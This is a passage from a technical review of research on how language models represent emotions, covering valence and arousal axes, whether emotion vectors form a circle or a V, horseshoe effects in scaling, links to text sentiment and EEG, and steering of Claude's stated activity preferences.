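The correlation stays positive from layer 27 onward. It averages 0.73 between layers 35 and 40, about the same as PC1's correlation with valence in those layers. This is the best evidence for a two-axis arrangement in any open model, and it spans many layers.

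Before layer 27, arousal aligns better with PC1 or PC3 than with PC2. At layer 26, the absolute correlation between PC2 and arousal is only 0.41, but the best combination of PC2 and PC3 reaches 0.71, close to the 0.75 it reaches at layer 31. Most of the arousal information was therefore already present at layer 26, but it was split between PC2 and PC3. Sofroniew and colleagues' remark about a mix of PC2 and PC3 suggests that something similar happens in Claude.

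In the static embeddings, before any layer has run, PC2's correlation with arousal is 0.18. Hollowell concludes that the network's layers have to compute arousal, whereas much of valence comes from vocabulary. This favors the circumplex, because it suggests that the model infers from a story how activated a character is. However, the baseline only checks PC2. Other components of the embeddings could contain arousal information, and regressions on older word vectors did recover some of it.

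Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated, despite the close match with Claude at layer 31, because the evidence is weaker with smaller sets of emotions and in earlier layers.

### Why the second component is unstable

The variance shares in Gemma 2 27B offer a simple explanation for why the second axis is less stable than the first. PC1 explains 26.7% of the variance, PC2 13.4% and PC3 11.6%. PC1 explains about twice as much as any other component, so its direction is easy to identify. PC2 and PC3 explain similar amounts, so their directions are hard to pin down, and adding or removing a few emotion vectors can change them considerably.

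A rule of thumb from climate science, known as North's rule, estimates how serious this is. If a component explains a share λ of the variance in a sample of N independent items, the sampling error in that share is about

δλ ≈ λ √(2/N)

When this error is about as large as the gap to the next component, the sample can't reliably separate the two, and each estimated component is likely to be a mixture of both.

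Hollowell didn't apply this rule. The following figures are a new calculation from his variance shares, in percentage points.

| Number of emotions | PC1's error (gap to PC2 is 13.4) | PC2's error (gap to PC3 is 1.8) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 171 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 45 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 27 | 7.3 | 3.6 |

PC1 stays distinct even with 27 emotions. PC2 is barely distinct with 171 emotions, and with 45 or 27 its error is well above the gap. This matches Hollowell's finding that valence is stable at every set size, while arousal falls on PC2 only in the full set.

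His results for 27 emotions are close to what we would expect if PC2 pointed in a random direction. The best direction in the plane of PC2 and PC3 correlates with arousal at 0.75. If PC2 pointed at a random angle within that plane, its median correlation with arousal would be about 0.53, and the middle half of the correlations would run from 0.29 to 0.69. The observed median is 0.43, and the middle half runs from 0.19 to 0.65. These figures are a little lower, perhaps because small sets also mix in the fourth and later components.

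The calculation treats the 171 emotion words as independent random draws, but people chose them and many are near-synonyms, so they probably behave like a smaller sample. PC2's error would equal the gap between PC2 and PC3 at about 114 independent emotions. If the 171 words are equivalent to fewer than that, even the full set doesn't separate the two components. The calculation also applies the full set's variance shares to the smaller sets, whose own shares would differ somewhat.

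Sampling error can't directly explain the changes between layers, because every layer has the same 171 emotions. But the same near-tie makes PC2 sensitive to small changes in the vectors from any cause. Hollowell found that PC2's share of the variance stayed flat across layers while its correlation with arousal varied widely, as we'd expect if the axes were rotating within the cross-section.

An unstable PC2 therefore means that arousal doesn't explain clearly more variance than the next dimension, though models may still represent arousal. This is still a problem for a strict circumplex, in which two dimensions are enough and no third should explain nearly as much variance as the second.

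Hu and Flaxman (2018) found a similar near-tie in *Multimodal Sentiment Analysis To Explore the Structure of Emotions*. They trained a neural network to predict which of 15 emotion tags people had put on their Tumblr posts, then ran PCA on the predicted probabilities across posts. The first three components explained 28.8%, 16.4% and 14.6% of the variance, which they took as evidence against a simple two-factor model. Their PCA covered many posts rather than a short list of emotions, so sampling error is a much less likely reason for their near-tie.

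### Dominance as a rival

If arousal has a close competitor for the second axis, it is probably dominance, or how much in control someone feels. For example, anger and fear are both unpleasant and high in arousal, but an angry person usually feels more in control than a frightened one.

*Emotions Where Art Thou* interprets the second component as dominance in Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral. Its texts are neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions, so emotion is the main thing that varies. The researchers analyzed individual sentences rather than one average per emotion, then looked at the order of the emotions along each component, but didn't compare that order with human ratings of dominance. This is weak evidence that the component is dominance rather than arousal, because angry and excited people are often both activated and in control, and readers could easily see either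 one in an ordered list of emotions.

The words at the ends of Gemma 2's PC2 are ambiguous in the same way. Hollowell lists "playful", "outraged" and "indignant" at one end and "nostalgic", "serene" and "depressed" at the other. If PC2 were purely arousal, words like "terrified" and "hysterical" should be among the most extreme, but the three high-arousal examples are all fairly assertive and none is a fear word. Three examples are too few to draw a conclusion from, and PC2's correlation of 0.64 with arousal across 161 emotions shows that arousal is at least a large part of it.

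Dominance would fit the broader version of the good–bad reading because it resembles Osgood's potency factor, which runs from weak to strong. In his first study, potency was slightly larger than activity, and both were much smaller than evaluation. Gemma 2 has a similar pattern, with one large component followed by two smaller ones of similar size. However, the sizes depend on which words and scales researchers choose, so the resemblance could be a coincidence.

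Ratings of emotional situations also suggest that models and people agree most clearly on valence and differ on the second axis. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compares how people and language models describe emotions on 17 appraisals, which are judgments about a situation, such as how pleasant it is. The first component follows pleasantness and enjoyment in both groups, but the appraisal most closely tied to the second component differs between them. This evidence comes from ratings rather than activations.

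Hollowell lists dominance as an open question and suggests looking for it in PC3. The NRC-VAD lexicon already has dominance ratings for 161 of his emotions, so the test would need no new stories or activations. Because PC2 and PC3 mix so easily, it would be better to examine them together and check whether the plane they span separates anger from fear as well as excitement from calm.

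## Whether the emotions form a circle

Valence and arousal can be the two leading axes whether the emotions form a circle, a filled disc or a V. Researchers therefore have to test the shape itself to find out whether models have recovered the circumplex, Russell's circle of emotions.

### A perfect circle has no leading axis

Russell's eight categories, placed 45° apart on a circle of radius 1, show what an ideal circumplex predicts.

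| Category | Valence | Arousal | Valence squared | Arousal squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pleasure | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Excitement | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Arousal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Distress | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Misery | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Depression | −0.71 | −0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sleepiness | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Contentment | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

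Valence and arousal each explain half the variance, so PC1 could point in any direction. Removing arousal and sleepiness, the two categories that differ only in arousal, leaves the sum of the squared valence values at 4 but reduces the sum of the squared arousal values to 2. Valence then explains twice as much variance as arousal, even though the other six categories still lie exactly on the circle.

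The real ratios are about the same. PC1 explains 2.0 times as much variance as PC2 in Gemma 2 27B, and 1.7 or 1.9 times as much in Claude, depending on which published shares we use.

Stretching the circle along the valence axis has the same effect as missing words. Multiplying the valence coordinates of all eight words by 1.41 doubles the valence variance. Unlike missing words, stretching is incompatible with a strict circumplex.

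The choice of emotion words probably explains part of valence's lead over arousal. Hollowell sorted the 171 emotions into ten families, and only astonishment (12 words) and lethargy (4 words) seem close to pure arousal or pure calm. These two families make up 9% of the list, but would make up 25% if the words were spread evenly over eight positions on a circle. If the other 155 words were spread evenly over the remaining six positions, valence would explain about 1.5 times as much variance as arousal. This estimate is rough because the families are broad and their boundaries are unclear.

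A strict circumplex also requires all emotions to be about equally far from the center. In Gemma 2, an emotion's distance from the center (the length of its vector) correlates with its position on PC1 at 0.41, so pleasant emotions tend to lie further out. Words for general unhappiness, such as "troubled" and "upset", have the shortest vectors.

The lengths are still fairly similar. Around layer 31, their average is about 4.5 times their standard deviation. This doesn't show that the emotions form a ring, because the lengths are measured across all 4,608 dimensions, and distances from the center become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. A normal cloud spread evenly over ten dimensions would have a ratio of 4.4.

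### Scoring the circle

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* measures roundness in two dimensions. After placing 27 emotions on its fitted valence and arousal axes, it finds the circle that fits them best and computes each emotion's distance r from that circle's center. Circularity is the average distance divided by the standard deviation of the distances:

circularity = mean(r) / SD(r)

On a perfect circle, all the distances are equal, so the standard deviation is zero and the score is infinite. The three models score 4.08, 3.13 and 2.76. To interpret these scores, we need to compare them with the scores of other shapes, which we can calculate.

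If the points fill a disc of radius 1 evenly, their distances from the center have density 2r, because a thin ring at distance r has an area proportional to r. The mean distance is 2/3 and the mean square is 1/2. The variance is 1/2 − 4/9 = 1/18, and the standard deviation is 0.236. The circularity, which is the mean divided by the standard deviation, is 0.667 / 0.236 = 2.83.

For points drawn from a two-dimensional normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in every direction, the average distance from the center is √(π/2), or 1.25, and the standard deviation of the distances is √(2 − π/2), or 0.655. The circularity is therefore 1.25 / 0.655 = 1.91.

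| Shape or model | Circularity |
| --- | --- |
| Perfect circle | Infinite |
| Circle stretched by 1.41 along valence | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 5 | 4.08 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 6 | 3.13 |
| Evenly filled disc | 2.83 |
| Qwen3-14B, layer 24 | 2.76 |
| Normal cloud | 1.91 |

Qwen3-14B scores slightly below a filled disc and Qwen3-8B slightly above one. Llama's score is more ring-like, and matches a disc with a central hole a little over a third as wide as the disc. By a rough calculation, though, only 27 points scattered at random over a filled disc would usually score between about 2 and 4, so only Llama's result is even slightly surprising.

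Russell's data would score above 6, because the distances of his 28 words from the center ranged only from 0.71 to 0.97. His categories were already arranged in a circle, which favors a high score, but the comparison still shows how far the models are from a clean circle.

The axes are another problem because they come from a regression that closely fits each model's own ratings of the 27 emotion words. Apart from rescaling and making the axes perpendicular, each emotion's position is the regression's prediction of its ratings. Any ring in the plot may therefore largely reflect how Llama rated the words.

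Fitting the center also makes a high score easier to reach. Any three points that aren't in a straight line lie exactly on some circle, and a short arc fits a large circle well. Circularity doesn't measure whether the emotions go all the way around, so a quarter of a circle would score as well as a whole one. The GoEmotions list has very few calm emotions, so its emotions may form only part of a circle.

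The scores also come from different layers. Llama's score is for layer 5, while the published plot of its circle shows layer 31. The paper reports similar geometry across layers, but if the researchers chose these layers for their high scores, chance would have inflated all three scores.

The paper also cites the similar radii of the fitted circles (0.37, 0.37 and 0.39). Fitting a circle to a filled disc would also give a definite radius, so this agreement isn't evidence of a ring. A better test would compute circularity on PC1 and PC2, which don't depend on ratings, with the center fixed at the average of all the emotions. Hollowell has released his vectors for all 171 emotions, so anyone could run this test.

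### A V with neutral at the bottom

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found a different shape. They gave Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B the Reddit comments in GoEmotions and asked each model to name the emotion. For each correct answer, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of the prompt. They dropped any category with fewer than 100 correct answers, which left 20 categories for Gemma and 16 for Mistral, including neutral.

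They trained a simple classifier to tell two emotions' activations apart and used its accuracy on new examples as the distance between the emotions. If the classifier was right 95% of the time for joy and anger, their distance was 0.95. They then used multidimensional scaling, as Russell had, to draw a map that matched these distances as closely as possible.

On the resulting maps, the emotions form a V, with neutral near the point, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant ones along the other. Choi and Weber saw this shape in nearly all of Gemma's layers and in all but the early layers of Mistral. Llama 3 70B Instruct also showed it.

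They also compared each layer's map with human ratings of valence and arousal from ANEW, an older set of norms that covers 17 of the categories. They rotated and resized the map to fit the ratings, measured how closely they matched, and repeated this 2,000 times with the emotion labels shuffled. The match was statistically significant in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers, 17 of Mistral's 32 and 34 of Llama's 80.

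This is good evidence that the maps are related to human ratings, but it doesn't show that they contain arousal. The test gives both axes a single combined score, so a map with a strong valence axis and a meaningless second axis could pass. It also can't distinguish a V shape from a circle.

Two dimensions also capture little of what separates the emotions. Choi and Weber measured how widely the variance was spread using the participation ratio,

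(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance along one dimension. If k dimensions share the variance equally, the ratio is k. Gemma scored about 17 and Mistral between 9 and 14, when the most that 20 and 16 points can reach is 19 and 15. Gemma did show an unusually large first dimension in 16 of its 42 layers, which fits a leading valence axis.

Some of this spread comes from how they measured distance. In Gemma the average accuracy was above 90% at every layer, so most pairs of emotions were almost equally far apart. If every pair were exactly equally far apart, the ratio would reach its maximum of 19 whatever the emotions meant. In Gemma 2 27B, by contrast, Hollowell's first three variance shares limit the ratio to at most 9.7, even though 171 emotions could span 170 dimensions.

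### The V in human ratings

Similarly, people tend to give higher arousal ratings to words they find very pleasant or very unpleasant than to neutral words. *Ousiometrics* describes this link in the ANEW norms as mild. Choi and Weber say that psychologists have increasingly adopted a V-shaped layout in recent years instead of a circle centered on neutral.

A V-shaped arrangement of emotions is easy to mistake for a circle if we look only at correlations. Arousal rises with valence along one arm of the V and falls along the other, so the two trends cancel out. Russell found a correlation of 0.03 between the valence and arousal ratings of his words, which is what we'd expect from either shape. PCA has the same limitation, because PC1 and PC2 are always uncorrelated.

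The shape also depends on which words researchers include. General vocabulary contains many words like "table" that are neither pleasant nor exciting, and these form the bottom of the V, but lists of emotion words contain few of them. When *Ousiometrics* plotted 27 of Russell's 28 words using Mohammad's modern ratings of general vocabulary, most lay near a rough circle, with "tense" the clearest exception. Russell had chosen words from all around the circle, so this doesn't show that emotion words in general form a circle.

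The same issue affects Choi and Weber's maps. They include a point for neutral text, while the set of 171 emotions has no neutral category. Their cut-off also removed relief, one of the few calm and pleasant emotions in GoEmotions, because Gemma had named it correctly only 55 times. Removing most of the calm emotions from a circle and adding a neutral point could make it look much like a V.

### How one axis can look like two

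A V shape can also appear when the emotions differ along only one gradient, if the measured distance between them stops growing once they are far enough apart on it. Ecologists call this the arch effect, or the horseshoe effect when the ends of the curve also bend inward.

Suppose five emotions differ only in pleasantness. A classifier tells neighbors apart 71% of the time and every other pair 100% of the time. Multidimensional scaling then gives these positions:

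| Emotion | First axis | Second axis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very unpleasant | −0.43 | 0.35 |
| Unpleasant | −0.43 | −0.10 |
| Neutral | 0 | −0.51 |
| Pleasant | 0.43 | −0.10 |
| Very pleasant | 0.43 | 0.35 |

The first axis follows pleasantness and explains 47% of the variance. The second explains 33% and is lowest for neutral and highest for the two extremes, so it resembles arousal or intensity, although nothing in the example involves arousal. The points form a curve because the distances are based on accuracy, which can't exceed 100%. The two extremes should be twice as far from each other as either is from neutral, but all three distances are 1, so the three points can't lie on a straight line.

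Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, worked out the mathematics after finding such curves in the voting records of the US House of Representatives. They placed points evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and replaced the true distance d between two points with 1 − e⁻ᵈ, which levels off as d grows. For a point at position x, the first two axes are then approximately

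first axis: sin(3.67(x − ½))

second axis: cos(6.39(x − ½))

The first function rises along almost the whole line. The second rises to a peak in the middle and then falls. The sign of an axis is arbitrary, so the curve can open either way. The second axis has about a third of the first's variance, so a sizable second axis doesn't by itself show that a second property exists.

Choi and Weber's distances meet the conditions for an arch, because their main measure cannot exceed 100% and Gemma's accuracies are close to that limit. Choi and Weber report that their findings hold under other measures and methods, but these checks rule out only some versions of the problem.

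The best check replaces accuracy with one minus the cosine similarity between the emotions' average activations, which doesn't have the same ceiling. The resulting maps still matched human ratings significantly across all layers, so the match is unlikely to come from the accuracy ceiling alone. But it might again come mostly from valence, so it doesn't show that the second axis is arousal.

Changing the distance measure may not remove an arch. *Uncovering the Horseshoe Effect in Microbial Analyses* (Morton, Toran and colleagues, 2017) simulated samples along a gradient, each sharing some species with its neighbors and none with distant samples. PCA with ordinary straight-line distance produced a horseshoe, because the distance between two samples stops increasing once they share no species, however far apart they are on the gradient. Something similar could happen in a language model if terrible,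 neutral and wonderful events activate mostly different features.

Morton and colleagues argue that such a curve reflects a bent path that the samples follow in the original space, and isn't merely an artifact of the method. If that's true of emotions, the V in these models is real, but its second axis doesn't necessarily represent arousal.

Choi and Weber also used Isomap, which measures the distance between two points along a path through their neighbors rather than in a straight line. With only one dimension, Isomap appeared to unroll the V into a line, and it preserved the emotions' neighbors much better than ordinary scaling did. With more dimensions, the two methods differed little. Choi and Weber interpret this pattern as a sign of modest curvature in the models' emotion space. Isomap also arranged the human ratings in a smooth one-dimensional sequence. An arch along a single gradient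 would unroll in the same way, but a full circle would have to be cut before it could be flattened into a line.

Choi and Weber also found a V shape in recordings of brain activity from 123 people watching emotional video clips, again using classifier accuracy as the distance. They cautiously suggest a parallel between models and brains. However, the same shape could also appear in such different data if the method tends to produce it.

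Steering provided little evidence for the V. If emotions lie along a V, pushing a model straight from joy to anger might take its activations through a region it never normally uses. Choi and Weber tried going through neutral instead, by combining a push from joy to neutral with one from neutral to anger. Three people rated the coherence of Llama's sentences from 1 to 10, and the average was 2.40 with the combined pushes and 2.47 with the straight push. This is a weak test of the V, because two pushes applied to the same activation may add up to one straight push.

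### A weaker V in Gemma 2 27B

The clearest way to tell an arousal axis from an arch is to compare emotions that are equally pleasant but differ in arousal, such as serenity and excitement. In an arch, an emotion's position on the first axis determines its position on the second, so the two would be close together, whereas an arousal axis would separate them.

Gemma 2 27B passes an informal version of this test, since "serene" and "playful" are both pleasant but are at opposite ends of PC2. Hollowell also looked for the V directly by correlating each emotion's distance from neutral valence with its position on PC2. A perfect V would give a correlation of 1 and a full circle would give 0. He found 0.24, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.38.

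The emotions in Gemma 2 therefore form a slight V, but its correlation of 0.24 means it accounts for only about 6% of the variation along PC2, while arousal ratings account for about 45%. PC2 in this model is not just a bent copy of the valence axis, though this doesn't settle what produced Choi and Weber's maps. Even a correlation near zero wouldn't show that the emotions form a circle, because a filled disc would give the same result.

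### Turning the axes

If the emotions formed a perfect circle, the axes could be chosen for convenience. In 1985 the psychologists David Watson and Auke Tellegen proposed a pair rotated 45° from Russell's axes of valence and arousal. Their positive affect axis runs from sluggish to enthusiastic, and their negative affect axis runs from relaxed to distressed. Joy and misery are mixtures of these two, just as excitement and distress are mixtures of valence and arousal.

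*Ousiometrics* makes a similar proposal for words in general. It analyzes Mohammad's ratings of about 20,000 English terms for valence, arousal and dominance, and finds that two dimensions, goodness and aggression, explain 55.6% and 35.3% of the variance. Rotating these dimensions by 45° gives one axis from weak to powerful, with "triumphant" near the powerful end, and another from safe to dangerous, with "murderer" near the dangerous end.

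Power and danger each explain 45.5% of the variance, which might seem to make them an especially natural pair. But turning any two uncorrelated axes by 45° splits their variance evenly. If the original variances are a and b, each new axis has

(a + b) / 2

and the correlation between the new axes is (b − a) / (a + b). With 55.6 and 35.3, these formulas give 45.5% and −0.22, exactly the values that the paper reports. The even split is therefore a result of the rotation.

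The paper's better argument for the rotated axes is based on word frequency. In seven collections of text, including English fiction, *The New York Times* and Twitter, commonly used words lean toward the safe end but are roughly balanced between weak and powerful. On the original axes, the same lean appears as two preferences, for good words and for gentle ones. A separate analysis of 2,000 fictional characters rated on 464 traits supports the rotated axes more directly, because it produced axes similar to power and danger without any rotation.

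A safe–dangerous axis would fit some findings about language models. For example, Claude's "afraid" vector became more active as the Tylenol dose rose. PC1 in Gemma 2 also fits partly, since its most extreme unpleasant words are "terrified", "hysterical" and "frightened" rather than words for misery.

PC1's correlations with valence (0.72) and arousal (−0.13) suggest that it is turned at most slightly from pure valence, with its unpleasant end toward danger. If the two ratings are nearly uncorrelated among the 45 rated words, the angle is about 10°, rather than 45°. Even the 10° could be noise, because the 95% interval for the arousal correlation runs from about −0.41 to 0.17.

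Rotating Gemma 2's first two components by 45° would give two axes with about 20% of the variance each and a correlation of about 0.33 between them. They would describe the same plane equally well, but neither would be the direction of greatest variation for these 171 words. On a true circle, that direction depends entirely on where the words are concentrated. Adding many more words like "panicked" and "tranquil" to the list would shift PC1 toward an axis running from danger to safety, even if the model stayed the same.

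## Whether the axis measures feeling, text sentiment or reward

In a typical story about joy, the character feels good, the prose is positive in tone and events go well for the character. In a typical story about despair, all three are reversed. PC1 could follow any of them, and correlating it with ratings of single words can't distinguish between them. Some researchers have therefore derived separate directions for sentiment or reward and compared them with emotion vectors from the same model.

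### The angle between emotion and sentiment

Khan and colleagues compared valence with text sentiment most directly, in two small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters). To get a valence direction, they averaged the emotion vectors for joy, love, excitement and gratitude, then subtracted the average for sadness, anger, fear and disgust. To get a sentiment direction, they subtracted the average activation over negative texts from the average over positive ones, once with sentences from film reviews and once with tweets.

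The researchers chose which emotions went on each side of this valence direction, so it isn't PC1. The comparison can show how close emotional valence is to sentiment, but not whether either accounts for the most variation among the emotion representations.

| Model and texts | Cosine before neutral-component removal | Cosine after | Share of sentiment direction along valence | Share inside the whole emotion space |
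| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B, film reviews | 0.04 | 0.60 | 36% | 50% |
| 3B, film reviews | 0.23 | 0.55 | 30% | 41% |
| 0.5B, tweets | 0.08 | 0.72 | 51% | 67% |
| 3B, tweets | 0.17 | 0.66 | 44% | 63% |

(The fourth column is the square of the third. The last two columns use the cleaned vectors.)

Valence and sentiment look almost unrelated before cleaning but are clearly similar afterward. The whole change comes from deleting one direction, because in both models the first neutral component alone covers more than 99% of the variation in neutral text, far above the 50% cut-off.

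A large component in one direction can make its cosine similarity with another direction low, even if the two otherwise match. Suppose the valence direction is (10, 1) and the sentiment direction is (0, 1), where the first coordinate is the neutral component. Their cosine similarity is 1/√101, or about 0.10. If we set the first coordinate of the valence direction to zero, the two directions are identical and their similarity is 1.

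The steering results suggest that something like this happened in the Qwen models. Khan and colleagues added each direction at the same strength while the model judged a text, and measured how far its answer moved between "positive" and "negative". The uncleaned valence direction moved the answer only 13% to 28% as far as the cleaned one did, as we'd expect if most of its length was unrelated to sentiment.

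The neutral component may mostly reflect text length. If the first token has extremely large values, as it often does in transformers, it affects an average over all the tokens more in a short text than in a long one. Emotions that people tend to express in short comments would then differ from the others along that direction. Khan and colleagues averaged over every token, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues skipped the first 50, which would avoid this problem.

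The cleaned figures are therefore the better guide. A cosine similarity of 0.55 to 0.72 is far above chance in spaces with 896 and 2,048 dimensions, but it corresponds to an angle of about 44° to 57°, so the two directions are related but not identical.

The last column gives the share of the sentiment direction that can be built from a combination of the eight emotion vectors. It is 41% to 67%, compared with about 1% or less for random spaces of the same size. Most of that share lies along valence, and the other differences between emotions add only 10 to 19 percentage points. The remaining 33% to 59% of the sentiment direction lies outside the emotion space.

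Some of that remainder may come from differences between the source texts rather than between feeling and sentiment. The emotion vectors come from Reddit comments, which are closer in style to tweets than to film reviews, and the match is better for tweets. The cosine between the film-review and tweet sentiment directions would be a useful benchmark. If it is only 0.7, we could not expect emotional valence to match sentiment more closely than that.

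### Steering and deleting the emotion directions

The two directions also have similar effects on the models' answers, especially for tweets. For tweets, steering with cleaned valence moved the smaller model's answers 99% as far as steering with the sentiment direction did, and the larger model's answers 93% as far. For film reviews, the figures were 67% for the smaller model and 52% for the larger one. In every test, cleaned valence had a larger effect than any of 50 random directions.

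The gap between tweets and film reviews fits the idea that sentiment includes more than feeling. People often express their feelings in tweets, while film reviewers also judge the acting and the plot. However, tweets also resemble Reddit comments in style, which would produce the same gap.

Deleting the emotion directions reduced accuracy on tweets only slightly more than random deletions of the same size. For film reviews, the extra losses were 0.7 and 0.6 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Both experiments were exploratory, with 600 texts each, and the researchers had looked at the tweets before making the final comparison. They tested only two small models from one family, so the results provide little evidence about larger models.

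### Scoring film reviews with nine stories

An axis derived only from emotion stories can classify ordinary reviews. For *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote one very short story for each of nine categories: four pleasant emotions, four unpleasant ones and neutral. The joy story describes an unexpected acceptance letter. They had a language model paraphrase each story 50 times, averaged Qwen3-4B's activations for each category, and ran PCA on the nine averages.

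This direction is PC1, unlike the one in the previous study. It explained 41% to 58% of the variance across the 14 models tested, where an even split over eight dimensions would give each 12.5%.

They then scored texts by their positions along PC1. The method used no sentiment labels. The AUC was 0.832 for film-review sentences, 0.927 for tweets and 0.938 for Yelp business reviews. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

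Radwan and colleagues compare PC1's score of 0.832 with 0.837 for a classifier trained on 5,000 labeled sentences. But their appendix also gives 0.951 for a classifier trained on 5,000 labels from the same benchmark, and a small Qwen model reached the same score when asked directly whether each sentence was positive. PC1 evidently contains a good deal of information about sentiment, but probably not nearly all that's available.

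The result depends on what the stories describe. When the researchers replaced the content words with invented ones and kept the grammar, the AUC fell to about 0.52. In Llama 3 8B, *Nine Emotion Centroids* found an AUC of 0.50 for an axis built from the nine category names alone.

The method works in most of the 14 models, though not equally well. Radwan and colleagues checked each model's axis against people's valence ratings of 28 video clips, using written descriptions of the clips.

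| Models | Correlation with valence ratings |
| --- | --- |
| Six sizes of Qwen3, Mistral-7B | 0.93–0.94 |
| Llama-4-Scout, Gemma-27B, Gemma-4-31B, Phi-2 | 0.65–0.83 |
| Pythia-1.4B, TinyLlama-1.1B, BLOOM-560M | 0.03–0.28 |

The six Qwen3 models have nearly identical axes, which agree at 0.995, so the seven successes in the top row count as closer to two independent ones. The three failures are all older, small models. Size doesn't fully explain the failures, because the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 0.93.

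PC1's success on film reviews could come from tracking either the sentiment of the text or the reviewer's feelings. Many sentences in reviews describe only the film, but a reader can still infer the reviewer's feelings from them. Someone who calls a plot dull, for example, was probably bored by it.

In the same study, Radwan and colleagues used the method to build axes for 20 concepts, including politeness, envy, urgency and concreteness. Each axis separated the two poles of its own concept almost perfectly, with an average AUC of 0.97, and the average on the other 19 concepts was still 0.83. The axes apparently overlap a great deal, much like the rating scales in Osgood's studies, and good versus bad is an obvious candidate for what they share. However, the 0.83 is somewhat inflated because the researchers scored each axis in whichever direction worked better, and some of the overlap may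 come from differences in style that the stories share.

### The axis in brain recordings

If brain recordings had the same leading axis as language models, it would be harder to argue that text causes the pattern. Radwan and colleagues looked for the axis in EEG, which measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The recordings came from 123 people who each watched the 28 clips.

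Researchers examined 36 neural networks trained to identify which of nine categories a clip belonged to. None had seen the language model's axis during training. For each network, the researchers ran PCA on its average internal features for the nine categories and compared PC1 with the language model's axis. Networks whose PC1 matched the axis more closely were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.885.

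Radwan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,000 random directions, and about 6.5% of them gave a correlation at least as strong, so the result is not very specific to this axis. Better networks probably have clearer internal structure in general, so their accuracy could be related to many directions. The researchers put more weight on a second measure, based on differences between recordings within the same category, which gave a correlation of 0.738.

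The networks also learned from emotion labels that people had chosen. If pleasant clips are easier to confuse with one another than with unpleasant clips, a network trained on those labels may well separate the two groups. That separation can show that the recordings contain information about valence, but not that valence is their largest source of variation.

*Nine Emotion Centroids*, a follow-up by Radwan, includes a test without that training. The test runs PCA on a general-purpose EEG model's average features for the same nine categories. Joy and fear fell on the same side of PC1, so the axis looked more like arousal, and it separated pleasant from unpleasant clips with an AUC of only 0.512. Radwan had to use valence labels to find a direction that reached 0.72.

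The EEG results give little reason to reject text as the cause of the pattern in language models. Valence didn't lead in the one test where nothing pushed the features toward emotion categories. This is only weak evidence for text, because scalp recordings are crude and the signal was strongest over visual areas at the back of the head. The signal also came almost entirely from nine of the 28 clips, those meant to evoke anger, amusement and tenderness.

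Text and brains could also share the pattern because people react differently to pleasant and unpleasant things and write about those reactions. A model could then learn valence from text, even though the distinction began in people's reactions.

### Whether models need the axis to judge sentiment

Two tests of removing the axis seem to contradict each other. In Qwen3-4B, Radwan and colleagues deleted PC1 from the activations and trained a new sentiment classifier on the rest. The AUC fell only from 0.909 to 0.907. *Nine Emotion Centroids* deletes the axis at every layer and token while the model itself judges film reviews, and reports much larger effects.

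| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after deleting the axis | Average loss from deleting a random direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 88.0% | 82.5% | 0.2 points |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 84.4% | 68.6% | 0.9 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.6% | 50.5% | 0.1 points |

These results are compatible. A newly trained classifier can use any sentiment information left after the direction is deleted, and plenty was left. The model's later layers aren't retrained, so its performance drops if they normally get sentiment from that direction.

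Even so, the drop to chance in Qwen3 8B may overstate how much the model depends on valence. The random directions had the same length as the axis, but deleting the axis may remove far more of the activation, because a deletion removes whatever part of the activation lies along the deleted direction. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, deleting the emotion space changed 5% to 8% of the activations' squared length, while random deletions changed less than 1%. When they matched the sizes of the deletions, the extra loss on tweets fell from 8.6 and 9.2 points to 2.4 and 1.1. Some reduction was inevitable, because matching meant deleting only part of the emotion component.

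Another reason for caution is that deleting the axis caused the largest loss in a model family that doesn't respond to steering along it. Radwan could change what Llama and Mistral models wrote by adding the axis to their activations, but this didn't work for Qwen or Gemma models.

### Claude's preferences

The experiments so far concern how models judge text. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* found that steering can also change the tone of what they write. Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether emotion vectors affect what Claude chooses to do.

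They wrote 64 activities, ranging from helpful tasks to unsafe ones, and had Claude choose between every pair of them, in both orders. They used the 4,032 choices to compute an Elo score for each activity, the type of rating used for chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583.

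Next, they asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured how strongly each emotion vector activated on the words describing it. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to have higher scores (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to have lower scores (−0.74).

To test whether the emotion vectors influence the model's choices, the researchers steered with 35 of them on half of the activities and left the other half unsteered. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' Elo scores by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that would otherwise win half its comparisons would win about 77% with "blissful" steering and 15% with "hostile" steering. Across the 35 emotions, a vector's steering effect correlated at 0.85 with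 its original relation to preference.

This is strong evidence that emotion vectors affect Claude's stated preferences. It is weaker evidence on whether pleasantness or goodness is responsible, because the activities don't separate the two. Claude might avoid fraud because it represents fraud as unpleasant, as wrong or as something it has learned to refuse. The "hostile" vector has the same ambiguity, since hostility is both unpleasant and harmful. Activities that are good but unpleasant, such as telling a family that their child has died, would be a better test.

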